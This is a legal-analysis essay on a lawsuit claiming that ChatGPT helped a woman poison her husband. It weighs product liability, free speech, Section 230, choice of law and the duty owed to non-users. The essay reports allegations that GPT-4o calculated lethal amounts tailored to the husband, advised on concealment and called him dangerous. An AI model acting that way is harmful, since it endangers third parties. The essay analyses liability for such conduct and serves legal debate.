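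Much depends on what counts as "the design". OpenAI would win easily if jurors weighed all of ChatGPT's benefits against one alleged poisoning. James Gates will want them to consider something narrower, such as letting ChatGPT calculate a lethal amount for a man of a given weight, which has few legitimate uses. OpenAI can reply that it chose how strict to make refusals in general, rather than designing that answer separately, and that a stricter model might also turn away nurses, novelists and parents whose child has swallowed pills. Robin Feldman, a law professor quoted in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, expects courts to weigh an alleged defect against the effect of fixing it.

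Some safer designs were available in 2025. In April, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, with a separate monitor to detect prompts about biological and chemical threats. In the company's own test, the monitor caught 98.7 percent of the conversations that human testers had marked as unsafe. OpenAI could have tried a similar monitor for poisoning, though it might have worked less well because ordinary people often ask about household medicines and rarely ask about biological weapons.

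OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the safe part of an answer and withhold the rest. If experts gave GPT-5 Cheryl Gates's questions and it withheld what GPT-4o had allegedly supplied, James Gates would have strong evidence that a safer design was feasible by August 2025. But the comparison would weaken his case if GPT-5 also gave the dangerous answers, or if it had written some of the original ones.

OpenAI announced its "safety summaries", which connect warning signs across chats, in May 2026. James Gates would therefore need an expert to say that OpenAI could have built them a year earlier. The argument is plausible because ChatGPT's memory feature already carried personal details from one chat to the next.

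### Product, service or expression

Both tests apply only to products. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". American courts developed strict liability for physical goods such as tools and cars, and do not usually apply it to services. ChatGPT is not a physical good, and OpenAI can change it overnight. But the company supplies the same software to millions of people who have no control over its design, which is close to the situation that led California to adopt strict liability.

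Judges in California have disagreed about a similar question in cases over social media and young people's mental health. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, ruled that the platforms were not products but let a negligence claim go ahead. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, examined the platforms feature by feature. Her *Order granting and denying in part* the companies' motions to dismiss allowed product claims over features such as weak parental controls and dismissed some others. Neither ruling binds the San Francisco court.

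OpenAI could also argue that James Gates is really suing over words. The nearest precedent is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to apply product liability to the ideas and expression in a book, and held that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. The court feared that publishers might otherwise avoid useful subjects.

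Like this case, *Winter* involved written information about poisonous things. But Putnam had not written the encyclopedia, and every reader got the same text. OpenAI's model wrote the replies to Cheryl Gates, allegedly adapting them to her husband's weight and the medicines in their home. The judges in *Winter* distinguished the encyclopedia from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be a product too.

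The charts are only partly comparable to ChatGPT. Like the mushroom guide, they were dangerous because they contained errors. James Gates's main complaint is that ChatGPT gave out information it should have withheld, even if every figure was right.

*Garcia* is the most useful decision for him so far. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which makes Character AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. The company argued that its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, rejected the argument and let the main product claims continue.

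Lawyers describe the ruling differently. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* (2025) says Conway found that the app is a product when the alleged defect is in its design. *The Listener’s First Amendment*, a law review article, says she treated the app like a product for the purposes of the motion without holding that it was one. The narrower reading is safer, because she was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, says *Garcia* confirms that courts are extending this approach to AI, but one trial judge's early ruling is limited evidence of that.

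Conway's distinction between an app's design and the ideas it expresses is also harder to apply here. Garcia objected to features such as the lack of age checks, which a court can discuss without judging any particular message, while James Gates objects to the messages themselves. He could describe the defect as a training method that rewarded agreement, or as the lack of a monitor that could stop a dangerous chat. OpenAI would reply that these are roundabout ways of saying that ChatGPT used the wrong words. That reply has some merit, but omitting a safeguard is still a design choice, even when the safeguard's purpose is to stop dangerous text.

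If the court decides that ChatGPT is not a product, James Gates would lose the strict liability claims, but he could still sue for negligence, as the plaintiffs before Judge Kuhl did.

### The First Amendment defense

The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a greater threat to the suit because it could also defeat negligence claims. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, published by AEI, a conservative think tank, argues that chatbot output is protected. If so, most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the Supreme Court's test for incitement, which requires speech to be both intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action. Months of private conversation would rarely meet that test.

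Supporters of this view also point to the effect on users. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* reports that one of them warned that without such protection, the government could dictate how chatbots answer questions about gender or marriage. This concern is serious, because a rule that treated everything a chatbot writes as unprotected would allow political censorship of a tool used by over a billion people. But not every kind of chatbot output necessarily deserves the same protection, since the law doesn't protect all human speech equally either.

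In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment did not bar a lawsuit accusing a publisher of aiding and abetting murder. A contract killer had murdered three people in Maryland after following the publisher's manual, *Hit Man*, and the victims' relatives sued. The court distinguished detailed instructions for a crime from abstract advocacy of it. The publisher later settled.

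ChatGPT's alleged instructions were more specific than the manual, which Paladin sold to anyone who ordered it. But Paladin had agreed, to get an early ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book. OpenAI would not concede such intent, and its Model Spec prohibited the help that ChatGPT allegedly gave. James Gates can use *Rice* to argue that instructions for a killing are not automatically protected, but the case helps him much less in holding a company liable for instructions it did not want its product to provide.

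In *Garcia*, Character Technologies compared its chatbots to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, according to Akin Gump. Conway let the company rely on its users' First Amendment rights but declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, she drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's doubts, in an earlier case, about whether the First Amendment protects algorithmic output when no human decides what it expresses.

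*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case summary by the free speech group FIRE, calls the judge's analysis "cursory". The criticism is at least partly fair, because engineers do decide what kinds of things a model should express, and the Model Spec is a long record of their decisions. But OpenAI may find this argument awkward, because presenting ChatGPT's replies as its own expression makes it harder to disown the worst ones.

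A court could avoid the general question by comparing ChatGPT to an adviser. The First Amendment does not prevent patients from suing a doctor over careless advice, even though that advice is speech. Feldman says the core question is whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers. ChatGPT can act as either, but if it calculated a lethal dose for a particular man, it was acting much more like an adviser.

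### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from being held liable as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of this, a social network is generally not liable for a user's defamatory post. The statute does not protect a company from claims over information that it created or developed, even in part.

OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT only rearranges text from other people's websites in response to a user's prompt. This defense is weak for the replies at issue here, because GPT-4o composed the answers to Cheryl Gates's questions and no website had published a calculation for her husband. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* also doubts that the defense would succeed. No appeals court has settled the question, and the defense might be stronger for a chatbot that quotes a web page word for word.

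California judges have also allowed some claims against companies that host other people's content. According to Mekelburg's *Social Media Giants Lose Challenge to Experts Testifying on Harm*, Kuhl held that Section 230 applies only when plaintiffs try to hold a company liable for "allowing that content to exist". James Gates may not need this ruling, since OpenAI's model wrote the text he objects to.

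### Rulings in 2026

The reported 2026 rulings leave the main questions open. *Garcia* settled in January, so no appeals court will review it. Character Technologies had asked to appeal early, but Conway refused in July 2025, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a presentation on the case.

In its February coordination order, the Superior Court of California called the grouped suits "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but the title is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* points out that the order did not address the merits.

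Two judges in San Francisco ruled against OpenAI on 13 April. One of them, federal judge Richard Seeborg, refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation*, a suit by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate, while a related state case continued, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The suit includes a strict liability claim, so it could eventually lead to a federal ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

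The same day, Harold Kahn, a state judge, ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account locked until a hearing in May and to give his chat logs to the woman suing the company. OpenAI had already suspended the account, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The emergency order does not decide whether ChatGPT is defective, but James Gates may be encouraged that a judge in the same court ordered OpenAI to produce another person's conversations within days.

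A Florida federal court may rule on the speech defense sooner. In September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has since argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI. In San Francisco, the families in the grouped cases were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on 1 December.

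### California law or North Carolina law

James Gates sued in California over an alleged injury in North Carolina. A 1995 North Carolina statute provides that "there shall be no strict liability in tort in product liability actions". If that law governs his case, he loses the strict liability claims even if ChatGPT is a product.

He would lose other advantages under North Carolina law. A plaintiff with a design claim there must prove that the manufacturer acted unreasonably and, usually, that it passed over a safer and practical alternative. The *Barker* test would instead make OpenAI justify its design. North Carolina also limits most punitive damages to three times the compensatory award or $250,000, whichever is greater. And it generally bars a negligence claim if the plaintiff's own carelessness contributed to the injury at all, while California only reduces the award. OpenAI might argue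 that he was careless to keep accepting drinks that tasted odd.

A California court starts with California law and considers another state's law only if a party asks it to. OpenAI would have to show that the two states' laws differ, which is easy here. The judge would then ask whether each state has a real interest in applying its own law. If both do, the judge would apply the law of the state whose interests would suffer more if its law did not apply.

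Two California Supreme Court decisions support different conclusions. *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974) concerned the death of a Mexican man in a California car crash. The court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages, reasoning that the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants and the case had none. James Gates can argue that North Carolina likewise passed its statute to protect its own businesses, which do not include OpenAI.

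*McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010) is better for OpenAI. A man exposed to asbestos at work in Oklahoma sued in California, and the court applied an Oklahoma time limit that ended his claim. It held that a state may want to protect out-of-state companies that do business there, as well as its own companies. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions in North Carolina, so the same reasoning could apply.

The manufacturer in *McCann*, however, was not Californian and had not designed its equipment in California. OpenAI made many of its decisions about GPT-4o in San Francisco, so California has a much stronger interest in regulating them. The result is hard to predict, but *McCann* makes the strict liability claims less secure than they would be for a Californian plaintiff. The court can also choose the law separately for each issue. Negligence is probably his safest claim, because it exists in both states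 and does not depend on whether ChatGPT is a product.

### AB 316

California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm". OpenAI therefore could not escape liability by arguing that GPT-4o gave the answers autonomously. It could still dispute causation or foreseeability, or blame another person, for example by arguing that Cheryl Gates's alleged crime was the real cause.

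AB 316 might not cover replies that ChatGPT wrote in 2025. California courts presume that a new law does not change the legal consequences of past conduct unless the legislature clearly says so. James Gates can argue that AB 316 only controls which defenses a company may raise in court, and that he sued ten months after it took effect. OpenAI can answer that removing a defense changes the legal consequences of what it did in 2025. If the judge chooses North Carolina law for the main claims, AB 316 may not apply to them.

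The dispute probably matters less than it might seem, because manufacturers have never had much success defending themselves by saying that a product behaved in a way nobody intended, and strict liability exists largely for such cases. AB 316 might help more with a negligence claim, by stopping OpenAI from using a language model's unpredictability as a defense in itself. OpenAI could still argue that it took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the particular failure.

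### The claim against Sam Altman

An executive is not personally liable for a company's wrongs just because he runs it. In California, a plaintiff must generally show that the executive took part in, authorized or directed the wrongful conduct. In *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986), the directors of a condominium association had made a resident disconnect her outdoor lights despite a recent crime wave, and an intruder attacked her that night. The state's supreme court held that directors may also be liable if they knew or should have known of a danger under their control and carelessly did nothing about it. The plaintiff must also show that a reasonably prudent person with the same knowledge would have acted differently.

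To support his claim against Altman, James Gates would need evidence such as an email in which Altman approved weaker safeguards against violence, or a report warning Altman that GPT-4o gave out instructions for poisoning. Proof that Altman wanted ChatGPT to grow quickly or spoke in favor of fewer restrictions would not be enough. Negligence suits this claim better than strict liability, which applies to the businesses that make and distribute a product but not normally to their executives as individuals.

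The complaint over Adam Raine's death alleges more specifically that Altman overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024. If that is true, it is the kind of personal decision that could make him liable. To connect it to his own injury, James Gates would still have to show that the extra testing would probably have uncovered the weakness and led OpenAI to fix it by the summer of 2025. OpenAI had revised the model several times by then. Altman also announced in October 2025 that OpenAI would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions, but police had already arrested Cheryl Gates, so that decision could not have affected her conversations.

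*Garcia* offers only limited help in deciding whether Altman himself did something wrong. Conway refused to dismiss Character Technologies' two founders from that case, which Tech Justice Law called "especially notable." But the firm's summary describes a ruling about jurisdiction, meaning whether the founders' personal involvement with the product allowed a Florida court to hear claims against them. Altman runs a company based in San Francisco and would have little reason to contest a California court's jurisdiction.

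Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) lists Altman as a defendant, along with up to ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors. Plaintiffs use such placeholders when they expect documents to reveal who made a decision. News reports indicate that James Gates's suit names only Altman and OpenAI. If so, internal records might still show that someone else approved the safeguards he objects to. That would weaken the claim against Altman but wouldn't help OpenAI, because a company is generally responsible for what its employees do in their jobs.

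## What OpenAI owes to people who never used ChatGPT

To win his negligence claims, James Gates must show that OpenAI owed him a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards him. He blames his injuries on a chatbot that someone else was using. He accepted no terms for his wife's account, saw no warning on her screen, and could not stop conversations whose contents he did not know. The judge must find that OpenAI had a duty to him before jurors can consider whether the company was careless.

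### How being a non-user helps and hurts him

Under OpenAI's terms of use, most American users agree to take disputes to private arbitration and accept a low cap on damages. One spouse's agreement does not normally bind the other, so OpenAI probably can't use Cheryl Gates's acceptance of the terms against her husband. He recommended ChatGPT to her, so he may have had his own account, and OpenAI could argue that his agreement covers any dispute about its services. That argument would be weak, since his injury had nothing to do with his own use. Disney made a similar argument in 2024, when it cited a widower's trial subscription to its streaming service in a lawsuit over his wife's death, but dropped it after public criticism.

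OpenAI answered the lawsuit over Adam Raine's death partly by blaming the teenager's misuse of ChatGPT. James Gates has no such misuse to explain because he typed none of the messages at issue, although OpenAI can still blame his wife.

His distance from OpenAI also weakens his case, because American law seldom requires anyone to protect a stranger from another person's crime. He was not OpenAI's customer in these conversations, and the company may not have known his name.

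His lawyers can build an argument for a duty from three premises:

1. A company that sells a defective product can be liable to bystanders as well as users.
2. People and companies must take reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm to others.
3. A therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person may have to protect that person, and a company whose chatbot receives similar confidences should have to do the same.

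California law supports the premises about bystanders and foreseeable harm, within limits. The comparison with therapists is much more doubtful.

### Bystanders and defective products

The leading decision on bystanders is the California Supreme Court's *Elmore v. American Motors Corp* (1969). Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new car when sparks flew from underneath it and it swerved across the road into Anna Waters's vehicle. An engineer testified that the drive shaft had come loose. Waters had neither bought nor used Elmore's car, but the court held that she could sue its maker and the dealer under strict product liability.

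The California Supreme Court wrote that bystanders should, if anything, get more protection than users when injuries to bystanders are reasonably foreseeable. It reasoned that buyers can at least inspect a product and choose a reputable brand, while bystanders can do neither. James Gates fits this reasoning fairly well. He had slightly more say than most bystanders because he suggested ChatGPT to his wife, but he suggested it for report templates and could not inspect her chats.

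OpenAI's best objection is that a poisoning is someone's choice, unlike the failure of a drive shaft. Courts have been wary of holding manufacturers liable for crimes other people commit with their products. After a gunman killed eight people in a San Francisco office tower in 1993, survivors and relatives sued the maker of two of his guns. The California Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Merrill v. Navegar* (2001), but it relied on a statute that then protected gun makers, and no such statute protects chatbot companies.

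Under *Elmore*, OpenAI cannot defeat the strict liability claims just by pointing out that James Gates was not the user. Gates still has to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective, and that California law applies.

### Foreseeable harm and the duty of care

California's general negligence rule, set out in its Civil Code, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, but courts make exceptions for policy reasons. They usually weigh the factors listed in the California Supreme Court's *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), in which a guest sued his host after he was hurt by a cracked faucet handle that she knew about. On the facts alleged in Gates, some of these factors favor an exception and others weigh against one.

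| Factor | James Gates's argument | OpenAI's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability of harm | OpenAI had written rules for users who seek help with violence | Very few people who ask about poison ever use it |
| Certainty of injury | He describes a severe illness | No medical record shows that anyone poisoned him |
| Closeness of the connection | ChatGPT allegedly tailored its answers to him | His wife's alleged crime came in between |
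| Moral blame | OpenAI knew about sycophancy and gaps in its safeguards | OpenAI prohibited these answers and was working on the problem |
| Preventing future harm | Liability would encourage stricter refusals | OpenAI has already retired GPT-4o and changed its safeguards |
| Burden and wider consequences | Honest users lose little if ChatGPT refuses lethal calculations | Watching every user would invade privacy and block useful answers |
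| Insurance | A large company can insure itself or spread the cost | Some insurers now exclude claims involving AI |

A judge applies these factors to a category of conduct and leaves the details of each case to the jury. Here the judge would ask, roughly, whether carelessness in how a chatbot answers requests about killing someone tends to cause this kind of injury. At that level of generality, foreseeability favors James Gates, and the missing blood test matters little.

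The burden on OpenAI depends on what the duty would require. OpenAI already tries to train its models to withhold lethal calculations, but reading enough private conversations to find every potential poisoner would be far more costly and intrusive.

OpenAI could also argue that such a duty would expose it to unlimited liability, since a user might hurt anyone. California courts have dealt with that problem by limiting who can sue. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), the state's supreme court held that companies using asbestos owed a duty to people who breathed fibers a worker had carried home, but it limited the duty to members of the worker's household. A court could similarly limit a chatbot company's duty to people who were identifiable from the user's conversations.

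The more basic objection is that foreseeability does not always create a duty. A passerby can foresee that a drowning swimmer will die and still have no legal obligation to help.

### Making a danger worse or failing to prevent one

The drowning example comes from the California Supreme Court's *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021). Three athletes sued the sport's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee for failing to protect them from a coach who sexually abused them. The court held that a plaintiff must first show a special relationship or some other basis for a duty to protect someone from a third person. If the plaintiff does, a court then uses the *Rowland* factors to decide whether to limit that duty. The decision rejected the approach of some lower courts, which had treated the factors as enough to create the duty.

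Those steps apply when the defendant did not contribute to the danger. A defendant who increased it owes ordinary care even to a stranger. The test is whether the defendant's "entire conduct created a risk of harm", and the court warned against reducing this to a simple contrast between acts and omissions. Failing to brake, for example, is an omission, but it is part of driving dangerously. OpenAI's alleged failure to make ChatGPT refuse could likewise be part of running a dangerous chatbot.

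If Cheryl Gates had described a finished plan to ChatGPT, and it had only refused to help while OpenAI did nothing further, James Gates would be accusing the company of failing to prevent a crime, and he would have to show a special relationship. But if ChatGPT worked out lethal amounts and suggested ways to avoid detection, he can argue that it made the danger worse, and the ordinary duty of care applies.

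This explains why he stresses in his complaint that ChatGPT took part. According to 凤凰网, he says the conversations did more than mechanically supply public knowledge, and that after reading them he concluded his wife had not acted alone. He probably means this, but it also serves a legal purpose by presenting OpenAI as a contributor to the danger instead of a bystander.

His accusations fall on both sides of this distinction. The alleged calculations, advice on concealment and remarks encouraging his wife to fear him could all have added to the danger. The complaint that ChatGPT never referred her to the police or a therapist is mainly about failing to prevent harm, as is any argument that OpenAI should have warned him.

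OpenAI can argue that repeating facts from a toxicology textbook adds nothing to a danger that already exists. In *Brown*, the California Supreme Court noted that a defendant may be more involved than a chance spectator and still "play no meaningful part in exposing the plaintiff to harm". This argument works well for a statement that a garden plant is poisonous, but it is much weaker for the alleged calculations of what would kill James Gates.

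California courts have found that words can create this kind of danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the California Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenagers racing around Los Angeles to find a disc jockey. One of them forced another motorist off the road, killing him. The motorist had no part in the contest, but the station owed him ordinary care because its broadcasts had created the risk. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a state appeals court refused to extend this reasoning to Ozzy Osbourne's recorded songs after a listener's suicide. ChatGPT's replies are more like the live broadcasts than the songs, because the woman allegedly received them while she was deciding what to do.

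*Randi W. v. Muroc Joint Unified School District*, from 1997, is closer in another way. School officials had allegedly written glowing references for a man despite knowing he had been accused of sexual misconduct. Another school hired him, and a student there said he molested her. She had never seen the letters, but the state's supreme court held that the officials could owe her a duty because their misrepresentations created a substantial, foreseeable risk of physical injury.

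The decision covers false statements, but James Gates mainly objects to answers that may have been accurate. The decision would help him more with ChatGPT's alleged suggestion that he had a psychiatric disorder and was dangerous. If that suggestion was false and made his wife more likely to attack him, the comparison with the school references is reasonable.

### Whether a chatbot company is like a therapist

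James Gates could also argue that OpenAI should have protected him even if ChatGPT had given his wife no dangerous help. His best precedent is the California Supreme Court's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university clinic, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify. At the psychologist's request, campus police detained Poddar, then released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her about two months later.

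In Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California, the court held that if therapists determine, or by professional standards should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, they must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the facts, they may have to warn the intended victim or call the police. The duty arises from the relationship between therapist and patient, so it did not matter that Tarasoff had never been a patient.

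The order James Gates wants follows this decision quite closely, because it would cover only planned violence against identifiable people. California places nearly the same limit on therapists' duty.

One objection is that OpenAI is not a therapist. It does not accept patients one at a time or claim clinical training, and there is no established professional standard for what a chatbot company should notice. In some ways it looks more like the campus police, who had spoken to Poddar and knew of the concern about him. But the California Supreme Court dismissed the claim against the police because the plaintiffs had shown no relationship that created a duty to Tarasoff.

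Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has made the comparison with therapy harder to dismiss. In July 2025 he complained that a court could force the company to hand over users' most sensitive chats, according to A&E Crime + Investigation's *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Crimes Their Users Commit?* (2026). He has also suggested that conversations with AI might deserve the same confidentiality as therapy. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, replied that this confidentiality has limits when someone is in danger, according to Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026). It would be odd for OpenAI to gain a therapist's privilege without any of a therapist's duties, but it does not have that privilege now.

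A special relationship can also exist when a defendant is able to control a dangerous person. In the taekwondo case, an appeals court found such a relationship because the governing body had registered the coach and could bar him from coaching. OpenAI can suspend an account, which gives it some control over a user, but suspending Cheryl Gates's account would not have kept her away from her husband's drinks.

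Knowledge may be the most difficult part. The therapists in *Tarasoff* had concluded that Poddar was dangerous. No one has reported that anyone at OpenAI read Cheryl Gates's chats before her arrest, and the company did not necessarily know what she was planning just because a model processed her words. James Gates could argue that OpenAI should have known, especially if ChatGPT itself gave a conversation a title about secretly drugging a drink. A court would then have to decide what a reasonable company looks for, without the established practices of a profession to guide it.

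Even a human therapist might not have been liable, based on the published excerpts. Under a California statute, a therapist is liable for failing to protect someone only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. In the quoted messages, Cheryl Gates asks what would kill a man of her husband's size but never says she will kill him. The question would have given a therapist good reason for alarm, but a lawyer could dispute whether it was a threat.

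Warnings can also hurt people. Cheryl Gates told ChatGPT that she was afraid of her husband. If a user in her position really had a violent husband, telling him she had asked about poison could put her in serious danger. The *Tarasoff* court accepted some unnecessary warnings as "a reasonable price to pay" for saving lives, but it was considering a trained therapist who knew the patient. A reviewer who has seen only a few messages is more likely to make a mistake. Telling the police would usually be safer than contacting the person the user fears.

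In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (2026), law professor Anat Lior argues for a limited duty and says weak privacy rules make it easier to apply to AI companies, because these companies owe users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. This describes the law accurately, but it is a poor reason to give users even less privacy. People tell chatbots things they might tell a therapist, and some would stop if they expected the company to call the police.

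*Tarasoff* would also help little if the judge applied North Carolina law. Lior counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect, 17 that permit it, and four that recognize no such duty. North Carolina is usually listed among the four, and its appeals court wrote in *Gregory v. Kilbride* (2002) that the state does not recognize a psychiatrist's duty to warn third persons. Since psychiatrists there have no such duty, a North Carolina court would be unlikely to impose one on a software company.

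### Three invented cases

OpenAI may owe two duties to people who never used ChatGPT, and the two can lead to different results. The first is to take care over what ChatGPT tells users. The second is to act on what users tell ChatGPT, for example by closing an account or calling the police.

In the first invented case, a man asks ChatGPT whether a shrub in his garden is poisonous. ChatGPT says it is, describes the symptoms of poisoning and tells him to keep his dog away. A year later he uses the shrub to poison a neighbor. OpenAI should owe the neighbor nothing, because the answer was useful and nothing in the question suggested violence. If the company had to pay, it would have good reason to stop ChatGPT from giving safety advice about plants.

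In the second, a novelist spends months asking how a character might poison her husband and whether a detective would find out. Her questions resemble Cheryl Gates's in number and subject, but no real person is in danger. ChatGPT can help with the plot, the detective's mistakes and the character's guilt. It should still withhold a working method, since the method would also work in real life and a poisoner can pretend to be a novelist. OpenAI therefore has a duty to take care over ChatGPT's replies to her. It should not have a duty to report her, because a rule based on the number of questions about poison would also flag many crime writers, nurses and toxicology students.

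In the third, a man names his business partner, writes that he wants her dead before a meeting on Friday, and asks how to avoid being caught. ChatGPT must refuse. If an employee reads the exchange and finds the threat credible, OpenAI should also have to act, normally by calling the police. The man might be venting, and the police might not find him in time, but reasonable care does not require the company to be right every time.

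Cheryl Gates's alleged conversations at first resembled the gardener's and later came closer to the business partner's. Her early question about a plant needed only a careful answer. Once she asked about a man of her husband's weight, OpenAI would clearly have had a duty to withhold the answer. It is less certain whether OpenAI also had to act, because she states no plan in the quoted messages and perhaps nobody at the company saw them.

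### Where a workable line might fall

Lior (2026), in *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings*, proposes a duty to warn that begins only after an automated system flags a user and a person reviews the conversation. It would focus at first on the most serious and credible threats. One advantage is that a company would not have to read everyone's chats or act on an automated flag alone. Another is that jurors can understand the question of whether the company knew that someone was in danger and did enough.

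Its main weakness is that a company could avoid the duty by reviewing fewer chats. Lior recognizes this and expects courts to reject willful blindness, given the evidence that serious harm already occurs. That may be optimistic, since a company could defend reviewing less as respect for privacy.

A better rule would keep the two duties separate. OpenAI should have to take reasonable care over ChatGPT's replies whether or not an employee sees them, because it designs the system that writes them. It should have to warn someone or call the police only after a person has reviewed a credible threat against an identifiable target. A company that stopped reviewing chats would still be liable for careless answers.

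Eugene Volokh, a law professor emeritus at UCLA, told A&E Crime + Investigation that the question of liability for users' crimes "has no simple, general answer". Mary Anne Franks of George Washington University thinks Section 230 should not protect AI companies but considers real liability unlikely. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) applies contextual integrity, the theory that a disclosure respects privacy when it fits the expectations under which someone shared the information, to companies' policies on referring conversations to the police. On that view, a company that plans to report threats should at least say so clearly before people confide in it.

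James Gates might have another claim under an exception in *Brown*. A person who chooses to help someone must do so with reasonable care, and Tech Justice Law included a claim for failing to do this, called negligent undertaking, in the Lines complaint. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it had people review some conversations about harming others, so he could argue that it had undertaken to protect potential victims. California generally also requires that the careless effort increased the danger, replaced a duty that someone else owed the victim, or led someone to rely on it. No report suggests that he knew about the reviews or relied on them.

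*Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a complaint filed by Edelson PC, alleges stronger facts. Like James Gates, the plaintiff, an alleged stalking victim, was not the user. She alleges that an automated system shut down her stalker's account, that an OpenAI employee reviewed it and restored his access, and that the company did nothing after she reported him herself. If she can prove this, she does not need to argue that software "knew" anything.

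James Gates has no comparable public evidence. OpenAI says it banned the user and gave information to law enforcement, but no report gives the date of either step. If its employees first looked at the account after the police contacted them, he would have little basis to say they should have warned him. If they saw it in July or early August 2025, before the last alleged poisoning, his claim would be much stronger.

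## Whether ChatGPT's answers caused the harm

Even if OpenAI breached a duty of care to James Gates, he can win damages only by proving that the company's conduct caused his injury. He has to prove that his wife poisoned him and that ChatGPT's replies contributed. He must also overcome the argument that her alleged crime, rather than OpenAI's conduct, is the legal cause of his injury. The strict liability claims also require proof of causation.

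Jurors apply the "more likely than not" standard to each disputed fact separately, so a long chain of facts is easier to prove than it may sound. Suppose they think it 70 percent likely that someone poisoned the husband, 90 percent likely that his wife did it if anyone did, and 70 percent likely that ChatGPT contributed if she did. The probability that all three are true is only 44 percent, but he would win on each question. Legal scholars call this the conjunction problem. Under the state's standard instructions, the nine jurors who agree on one answer also need not be the same nine who agree on the next.

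### Proving that someone poisoned him

James Gates will almost certainly need a medical expert. In *Jones v. Ortho Pharmaceutical* (1985), a California appeals court held that a plaintiff must use expert testimony to prove the cause of an illness to a "reasonable medical probability", and that a mere possibility is not enough. An expert normally starts with hospital notes and test results, but Gates has neither, so his expert would have to work from his symptoms, their timing and the substances police found, and explain why other causes are less likely.

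His description of the illness supports both sides. In the complaint, as Daily Pioneer quotes it, he lists "extreme jitteriness" and heart symptoms, which a strong energy drink might cause without any poison. The severe confusion he describes is harder to attribute to caffeine. OpenAI could ask the judge to exclude the expert, because the California Supreme Court held in *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012) that judges must keep speculative expert opinions from the jury.

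Some evidence may still be available. If he tried to send messages while confused, his phone may contain garbled texts with exact times. A smartwatch might have recorded his heart rate, and relatives or colleagues may remember how he seemed. If police kept the syringes and droppers, a laboratory could test them for residue. A positive result would give the expert a particular drug to compare with his symptoms, though it wouldn't show that the drug was in his drink.

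Without such evidence, he would have to argue, as prosecutors could have, that his illness was too well timed to be a coincidence. That argument is probably strong enough for a civil verdict if the dates match closely, but much weaker if they don't.

### Proving that Cheryl Gates did it

If jurors decide that someone poisoned James Gates, they will probably need little more evidence to conclude that it was his wife. The handwritten note, the searches and the supplies all point to her, and no report mentions another suspect. OpenAI could still suggest an accident or question how she reached his drink after the couple separated.

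She may decline to testify because prosecutors could charge her again. California's Evidence Code forbids jurors to draw any conclusion from such a refusal, so James Gates could not present her silence as an admission. In federal civil cases, jurors can often hold a refusal against a party. If she still lives in North Carolina, the San Francisco court cannot compel her to attend the trial. Lawyers would have to question her near her home and show the jury the recording.

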